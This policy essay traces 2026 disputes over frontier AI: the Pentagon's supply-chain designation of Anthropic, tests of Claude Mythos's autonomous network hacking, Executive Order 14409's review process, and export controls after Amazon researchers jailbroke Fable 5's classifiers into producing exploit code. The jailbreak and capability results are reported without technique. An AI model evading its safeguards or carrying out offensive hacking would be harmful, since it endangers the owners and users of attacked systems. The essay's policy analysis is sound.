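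On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military systems. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions, on the grounds that the model was essential to national security.

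Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on March 3. A day later his negotiator emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

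The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael also gave practical reasons. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to their limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which media reports identified as the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said he feared the company might disable its software.

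Thayer (2026) makes the argument without alleging bad faith in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a pro-Trump policy institute. Thayer argues that a company may criticize the government or turn down its business, but if it reserves control over lawful uses of software that a mission depends on, commanders can't be sure the software will be available.

Anthropic said its limits reflected what Claude could do safely. It did not think the model was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. It denied having any way to alter or shut off a model already running on Pentagon systems, and said it had no objection to the operation its executive had asked about. Amodei repeatedly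 offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. The law at issue there covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. She held that officials had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing before acting. She also found that when nine agencies cut Anthropic off, they violated section 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which bars sanctions without legal authority.

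The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on, and on September 25 it upheld that designation two to one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that a good motive is no defense. Even if Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model, it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon would need new versions. The majority also thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

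Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deliberate subversion, which would not include openly enforcing a restriction that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

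The label Lin rejected is void, but the one under the 2018 law remains. It restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

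Even if Anthropic wins and the label is removed, the Pentagon could still demand "all lawful uses" and buy only from companies that agree. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

### What a customer wants from a model

A customer sets terms to protect itself, whereas a license is supposed to protect other people as well. The Pentagon wants models that follow its instructions and that foreign spies can't steal, so it has good reason to demand the kind of security that section 1513 describes. It has much less reason to limit what a model will do for it, and in 2026 it insisted on removing such limits. It also gains little from testing whether the public version of a model could help someone make a biological weapon, since that danger doesn't come from the Pentagon's copy.

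The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes this problem worse. If good motives are irrelevant, a developer that trained its model to refuse certain military tasks on safety grounds could count as a supply chain risk. This power could therefore penalize a developer for having too many safeguards, the opposite of what a safety license would do. CCIA, a technology trade group, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

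The Anthropic dispute is poor evidence that procurement brought licensing back, because the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on a model and did not object to Anthropic selling Claude to the public. The dispute did show that the administration would use security powers against a leading American developer. It did so again in June, with an export order against Anthropic.

### Other limits, and some replies

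A developer can turn down government work, as Anthropic did, and Anthropic could afford to lose the $200 million contract. Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors was a greater threat. Anthropic said the ban could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose it. The label that survived is narrower than the ban, although its effects may spread. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

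While the Pentagon was defending the ban on Anthropic in court, other officials were discussing how to use the company's new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. An agency's threat to stop buying is less convincing when other parts of the government want the product.

Supporters of procurement rules can reply that one company's refusal matters little if the others sign. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI quickly made a deal. A sound security standard imposed this way would have reached most of the industry. But because suppliers compete, the Pentagon can spread a bad condition just as easily.

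Contract terms also miss developers that don't sell to the government. Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 act bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, including DeepSeek's models, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). It doesn't stop a private hacker from downloading those models. A licensing requirement would also have trouble reaching foreign developers, but it could stop an American company with no federal customers from publishing a dangerous model's weights.

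The last difficulty is fairness to the developer. Routine procurement is fairer than the dispute suggests, since CMMC and FedRAMP both use published standards, and the Pentagon normally invites comments before it changes its contract regulations. Suppliers have weaker protections against exclusion. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic first and hear its objections later. Almost seven months passed between the designation and the court's decision, and the exclusion under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout. By comparison, a company that lost an aircraft certificate in an emergency under the 1958 aviation act was entitled to a decision on its appeal within 60 days.

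Congress could fix some of this by writing the security requirements into a statute, so that neither the Pentagon nor a developer could bargain them away, and by limiting the power to exclude suppliers over safety restrictions. Procurement could also train people whom a licensing agency would later need, as the 1906 drug law did before 1938. The assessment team under section 1533 might do the same for AI, though its members would learn to judge whether a model is good enough for the military. A licensing agency would also need people who can judge whether a model is safe to sell to everyone else.

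## April to June 2026: a model's hacking ability leads to a review order

In early 2026 the administration still opposed regulating AI, and its main quarrel with Anthropic was that the company's models had too many restrictions. In April, Anthropic announced a model so good at breaking into software that the company would not sell it to the public. Eight weeks later President Trump signed an order setting up government review of such models before their release, although Anthropic's model had harmed nobody and Congress had not voted on anything.

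### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over a few weeks, it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tools had checked five million times. The maintainers had fixed both flaws before Anthropic described them.

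Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and Anthropic was more worried about the second. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Anthropic's Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), reports that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into complete attacks and that this was a main reason for holding it back.

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. They would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and planned no general release. It first wanted to develop better safeguards and test them on a less dangerous model.

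This was a license for access, except that a company decided who qualified. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work. The company was also discussing the model with US officials, who blocked some of its plans to admit more organizations. Axios reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Commerce Department's testing center had the model, but CISA, which helps protect civilian agencies' networks, did not.

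### What outside testers found

Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as extraordinary, so independent evidence matters. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published the same month by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had solved any exercise at that level before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to capture and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture the whole network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model.

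Testers had told the model to attack and given it initial access to the network. The network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

In May the institute tested a newer version and published stronger results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The institute also estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and the two newest models were well above even that trend. However, only six of its tasks took experts eight hours or more, so it could no longer measure the best models precisely.

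| Published in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Complete attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
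| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Skeptics' best argument was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests, and its launch caused no catastrophe. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence published in June by the research group Epoch AI, found that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measured the ability to exploit flaws. It estimated that the version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

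Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch thought the model's practical advantage here was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

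The strongest evidence came six months after Trump signed the order, so it cannot explain his decision, but it helps in judging whether officials were right to worry. On December 1 the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a better-protected network with no deliberately planted way in, and both OpenAI models captured it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. The institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

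The conditions still favored the models. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). In Irregular's separate evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the older of the two models raised the success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware from 17% to 39%, but solved none in the hardest category.

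*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The restrictions and fixes may have worked, or criminals may have had less use for these models than the tests implied.

### Why hacking moved officials when biology had not

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI said they could not rule out that their models would help someone make a biological weapon, and the administration took no action against the models. The most likely reason for the different response in 2026 is that hacking ability is far easier to demonstrate. A company can check a reported flaw in its own product, and issuing a fix confirms that the flaw was real. An equally direct demonstration in biology would require making a dangerous pathogen. The largest laboratory trial had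 to use a harmless stand-in, and its results took months to appear, whereas British testers had results on Mythos Preview within the month.

The hacking results were also easier to interpret. No earlier model had captured the network, and this one did so three times in ten. It did the work itself, whereas beginners in the laboratory trial had to carry out the models' advice.

These tests showed what a model could do alone when testers gave it access to a network. They did not measure uplift, which would mean comparing criminals using the model with criminals using ordinary tools. Epoch tried to separate the model's contribution to finding flaws from the effect of the extra spending, but the gain was unclear. Officials acted on the demonstrated ability without waiting for the stricter proof that skeptics had demanded for biology.

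Federal agencies were also immediate targets, because they run the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else. Most of the order's second section concerns their defenses, often with deadlines of 30 days. A short review before release helps against hacking because software makers can fix flaws in that time, whereas a month is too short to prepare a population for a new pathogen. In biology, the administration could also turn to companies that make DNA, but hacking needs no physical ingredient that officials could control instead of the model.

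Politics also helped, because the administration could act on security without reviving Biden's policy by name. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research group IAPS, urged officials to treat the model as a national-security risk, language the administration already used. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service's July analysis of the order, describes a shift from "AI safety", such as giving models human values, to "AI security", such as protecting systems from attack.

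The news about Mythos Preview does not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well. It was sudden and revealed a possible harm, but the harm did not threaten any particular place or community, and officials were already discussing the model with Anthropic when the public heard of it. The news still led to a voluntary review order, so at least that kind of measure did not require a disaster.

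### The order that Trump would not sign

Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department had signed agreements with leading developers for CAISI to test their models before release. By May the White House had drafted an order that would add a process run by security agencies, in which developers could give the government a powerful model up to 90 days before release.

The administration was divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a faction that took the risk from frontier models seriously and wanted the order signed. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, did not. Trump's supporters were also split. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement urged him to go further and make testing mandatory.

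On May 20 the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. It canceled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) recounts that Sacks had called Trump that morning without telling other officials. He reportedly said parts of the industry worried that voluntary review could become de facto licensing, slow American companies down and give China the lead.

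Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) gives Sacks and Zuckerberg key roles in the lobbying. The industry had no single position. Musk publicly disputed having pressed for the delay, as PYMNTS noted, and OpenAI reportedly supported the order (SiliconANGLE, *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback*, 2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China.

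Some objections were practical. One industry source asked Axios why the Treasury should help lead a search for software flaws when CISA and NIST normally did such work. The source also said it was unclear whether a company that had lent a model to the government for 90 days could also give it to allied countries for testing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. Ninety-day reviews of those models would have overlapped, and Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the staff to handle them.

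They still favored the order. They thought it was about as mild as a federal measure could be, and that its opponents were really objecting to the government having any settled role. They argued that without the order, officials would still negotiate access to new models, but case by case and with no rules, until a serious attack pushed the White House into something hasty and much stricter.

Trump signed the order on June 2, twelve days after backing out. The main change was a review period of 30 days instead of 90. Sacks called this a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who opposed the order, was surprised at how little the opponents had won. Sacks also pointed to a sentence disclaiming mandatory licensing, but the leaked May draft already contained it.

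Sacks's phone call had delayed the order by less than two weeks, but another call could weaken or end the review.

### What section 3 provides

The review process takes up one page of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to set up the process. They had to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, but Commerce did not lead the work.

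Section 3(a) creates a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and for setting the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The section does not cover biological weapons or a developer's loss of control over its own model.

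Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers who saw them could train a model to do well or badly on them, but that doesn't justify hiding the threshold. Ball objected that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so researchers might not know whether the model they were training was covered. Samuel Hammond, who was less worried than Ball about licensing, suggested that the NSA keep its questions private and let anyone submit a model for testing, with CAISI in charge of the main evaluations.

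Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can then jointly choose those partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen important systems.

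The 30 days therefore run before release to partners, which may come well before release to the public. If a developer plans to give a model to selected companies on September 1 and to everyone on October 1, the government could have it from August 2, about two months before ordinary customers. Chilson noticed that the order also sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for officials to advise on who may have it, so the whole process could have no fixed end even though the review is limited to 30 days.

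The choice of partners may matter more than the length of the review. A bank or software company with early access can fix its systems before attackers get a similar model, while its competitors may have to wait. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that officials could use this choice to favor some companies over others, especially when the test behind it is secret.

Under the last clause, 3(c), nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for demanding a license, but the clause does not stop them from using some other law. Sacks described it as a ban, saying the order "expressly forbids" any new licensing or preclearance, which is stronger than the actual wording. The clause was also a small concession, since an executive order alone could not have created a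 binding license.

Section 3 has two parts of a license, a decision-maker and a covered category, but it has no ban on release, no standard that a model must meet, no burden of proof and no penalty. It also does not specify what should happen if the government finds a model dangerous. As written, it is weaker than merger notice, because a developer does not have to tell the government anything. A developer that does take part gets little protection. Under section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company whose review ran to 45 days could not sue to end it.

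### Cooperation or the groundwork for licensing

Microsoft and Anthropic welcomed the order when Trump signed it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called it an important step toward advancing innovation while protecting the public. Sacks, now defending it, said it would apply only to models that were a big step up in hacking ability, as Mythos Preview had been, and not to routine updates. He conceded that officials might try to turn the process into an "FDA for AI", but did not believe Trump would let them. That reassurance applies only while Trump is president, and the order contains no such limit.

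Ball thought the order was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime" and that its supporters could hardly describe the benefit. He asked what intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. They could find flaws in widely used software and get them fixed, which would be useful but wouldn't make the model itself safer.

The Congressional Research Service described the order as stopping short of licensing, and was more concerned that it might do too little than too much. Major developers could decline to take part, agencies could define covered models narrowly, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically asked for any to run the clearinghouse for software flaws that the order created.

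The two sides disagreed more about what would happen to a company that refused to take part than about the text. In a purely voluntary program, a company can refuse without consequences. But three months before the signing, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing a contract term, and any developer deciding whether to hand over a model would have remembered that. The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman pointed out that companies hoping to sell to the government would have to take part. That pressure exists without a licensing clause, and section 3(c) does not reduce it.

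On June 5 Trump issued a memorandum telling security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA would therefore be judging models that it also wanted to use. A similar conflict made the Atomic Energy Commission lenient, but the NSA could either approve a model quickly so that its own staff get it sooner or delay it so that others get it later. Hammond also warned that foreign customers might trust American models less if a spy agency had handled them first.

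A review that buys time helps only until similar models are available elsewhere. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AI Security Institute's work*, leading models with public weights performed about as well at hacking in mid-2026 as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. Thirty days is a substantial part of a four-month lead, so the review could help defenders, but it could not keep these abilities from spreading for long.

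Before the end of June, the government used export law, which section 3(c) does not affect, to make Anthropic suspend access to a model. Section 3 could otherwise have remained a modest program for fixing software.

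## June to August 2026: national-security powers are used to control model releases

Executive Order 14409 let developers release a new model without first showing it to the government. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Two weeks after that, OpenAI held back a new model at officials' request. Neither step relied on the order's review process, which did not exist yet, and Congress had passed no law on the subject.

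### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests for help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately made the classifiers block many harmless requests, so that someone who evaded them would probably still get nothing dangerous.

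Amazon researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, relayed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the next 24 hours were a scramble.

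At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, and made no exception for Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

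Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Fable 5 remained unavailable for several more days, although it had much stronger safeguards. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials cared mostly about who was using the model. Commerce lifted the controls on both versions on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

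Anthropic announced four commitments at the same time. It would give the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with staff to help test them. It would quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests. It would also work with officials and competitors on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

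Anthropic described these as partly a continuation of what it already did, while the law firm Steptoe's newsletter, *The Weekly Inference*, calls them conditions of Fable's return. Either way, Anthropic was not well placed to refuse. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that the company had recently filed to go public, and investors would worry about a company whose products the government could switch off at will.

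### Whether the danger justified the order

The government's case starts from Anthropic's own judgment in April that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general sale. Fable 5 ran on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so only its safeguards kept the public from using hacking abilities like those of Mythos Preview. If those safeguards failed, officials could not wait for Congress, or even for the usual months of public comment on a new regulation.

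David Sacks, no longer Trump's AI adviser but still co-chair of his council of science advisers, gave the fullest public account. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a "cyber weapon" work. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or pull the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that another official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks.

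Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the jailbreak. It tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is correct, the order kept foreigners from using Fable 5 for something they could already do with a Chinese model.

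Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that finding, but outside specialists mostly agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the ban. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, cites another researcher who read the findings and thought Amazon had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

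The government may have had evidence that it did not disclose. Rasser wrote on July 23 that it was still unclear what the technical details were and whether any third party had checked them. On the public evidence, though, the case for having an emergency power is much stronger than the case for using it here. A serious jailbreak of a model like this could require action within hours, but this one appears to have required a patch. Rasser recommends patching and monitoring for narrow jailbreaks.

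R Street also had practical objections. Export controls work best on physical goods, which inspectors can count and trace by serial number. A foreign user of an online model can hide their location with a virtual private network, and the letter did not stop an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the answer abroad. The order only worked because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. If developers learn to verify nationality, a similar order would leave the model available to every American, including criminals.

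R Street also suspected favoritism, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws and Commerce took no action against that model. The administration was still fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's supply chain label. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order as proof that he had been right to cut the company off.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a notice that one company now needs a license for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately and without public comment. Commerce had used them before, for example to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Just Security notes that none had applied this broadly, to foreign nationals everywhere.

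Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that the letter cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is a regulation covering exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter, however, applied equally to a Canadian schoolteacher and a Russian spy, and it did not explain which intelligence uses the models made possible. The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

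Both provisions require an export, such as sending the model's weights to a server in France. Commerce also relied on the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. For example, a company makes a deemed export when it hands controlled blueprints to a visiting foreign engineer. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives answers to their questions, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls.

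The *Harvard Law Review* essay says it is a considerable stretch to call that a release. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. It also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

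Commerce's best reply would be that people can copy a model by using it. In distillation, a competitor sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of doing this through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The analogy with object code weakens the reply, because object code does not become a release just because someone could laboriously copy it.

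Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He separates three things that Commerce might control:

- The weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. However, a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem.
- A model's answers might also qualify. The export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes instructions for building attack software.
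- Access to the running model is the hardest to justify. Foreigners have traditionally been able to use American online software without an export license. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

Rozenshtein concludes that the authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. A ban on all foreign access makes legal sense only as a precaution, if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disputed whether they could. The letter also fits his second theory poorly, because it named the two models but not particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help to build. A more carefully drafted letter might hold up better in court.

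The Commerce Department could have added the models to its published list of controlled items, but the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have added model weights to it. Sanctions laws cover some cloud services, but they exempt "informational materials", which could include a model's answers.

A court may eventually settle the question. Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government on June 23 in federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports the company's argument that the order went beyond both the export statute and the emergency-powers law. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the company sued, which removed the immediate harm. A month after the complaint, Rasser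 still described the legal question as unsettled.

The export statute also makes Commerce's decisions harder to challenge, because it exempts them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions for court review and section 558's limits on sanctions. Anthropic relied partly on section 558 when it won in California against the Pentagon's label, and it could not easily repeat that argument against an export order. Legion claims that Commerce acted outside the statute altogether, which is one of the few kinds of claim the exemption still allows.

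### Why a lasting license would need Congress

When Trump signed the June order, Just Security published an analysis arguing that the president could not create mandatory licensing without an existing statute or a new one, and that courts would immediately stop any attempt that lacked plausible legal backing. Ten days later Commerce imposed controls using an existing statute that gave them a plausible legal basis, and no court intervened during the 18 days they lasted.

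A permanent system would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before the executive branch decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Rasser notes that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against Trump's emergency tariffs, and Legion relies on it too. Congress wrote the export laws to control what leaves the country, and using them to require approval for every frontier model before Americans can buy it would be very different.

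The First Amendment raises a separate problem that a new act of Congress would not remove. The lawyer Preston Byrne argues that someone using a language model is both speaker and listener, so controlling that use means regulating expression. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, wants courts to take up such arguments and expects this to limit regulation without making it impossible, especially if the rules apply to companies and not to particular models. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, doubts that the courts would go that far, since governments already regulate many things that are partly speech. Thezvi predicts that if the courts did, the government would restrict training instead.

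Congress could pass a statute with definite standards and prompt court review. This would be easier to defend than a private letter, because courts dislike permit systems that leave officials free to decide what people may publish.

Congress could do less about political control. Around the time Fable 5 returned, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can remove the heads of most independent agencies at will. If Congress created a commission to license AI models, the president could probably fire members who were slow to approve an ally's model or quick to approve an opponent's. Rasser proposes fixed, staggered terms for a new agency's leaders, but after the ruling these would give them little protection from removal. Published standards and a right to sue would therefore matter more.

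### GPT-5.6 and the request that OpenAI accepted

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On June 26, OpenAI gave access to about 20 customers, whom it did not name. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company sent officials a list of names and that officials responded with feedback.

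OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that Sol, the most capable of the three GPT‑5.6 models, did not reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack. OpenAI accepted the delay as the fastest way to a general release. It added that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default", because the process kept the tools from people who needed them, including defenders.

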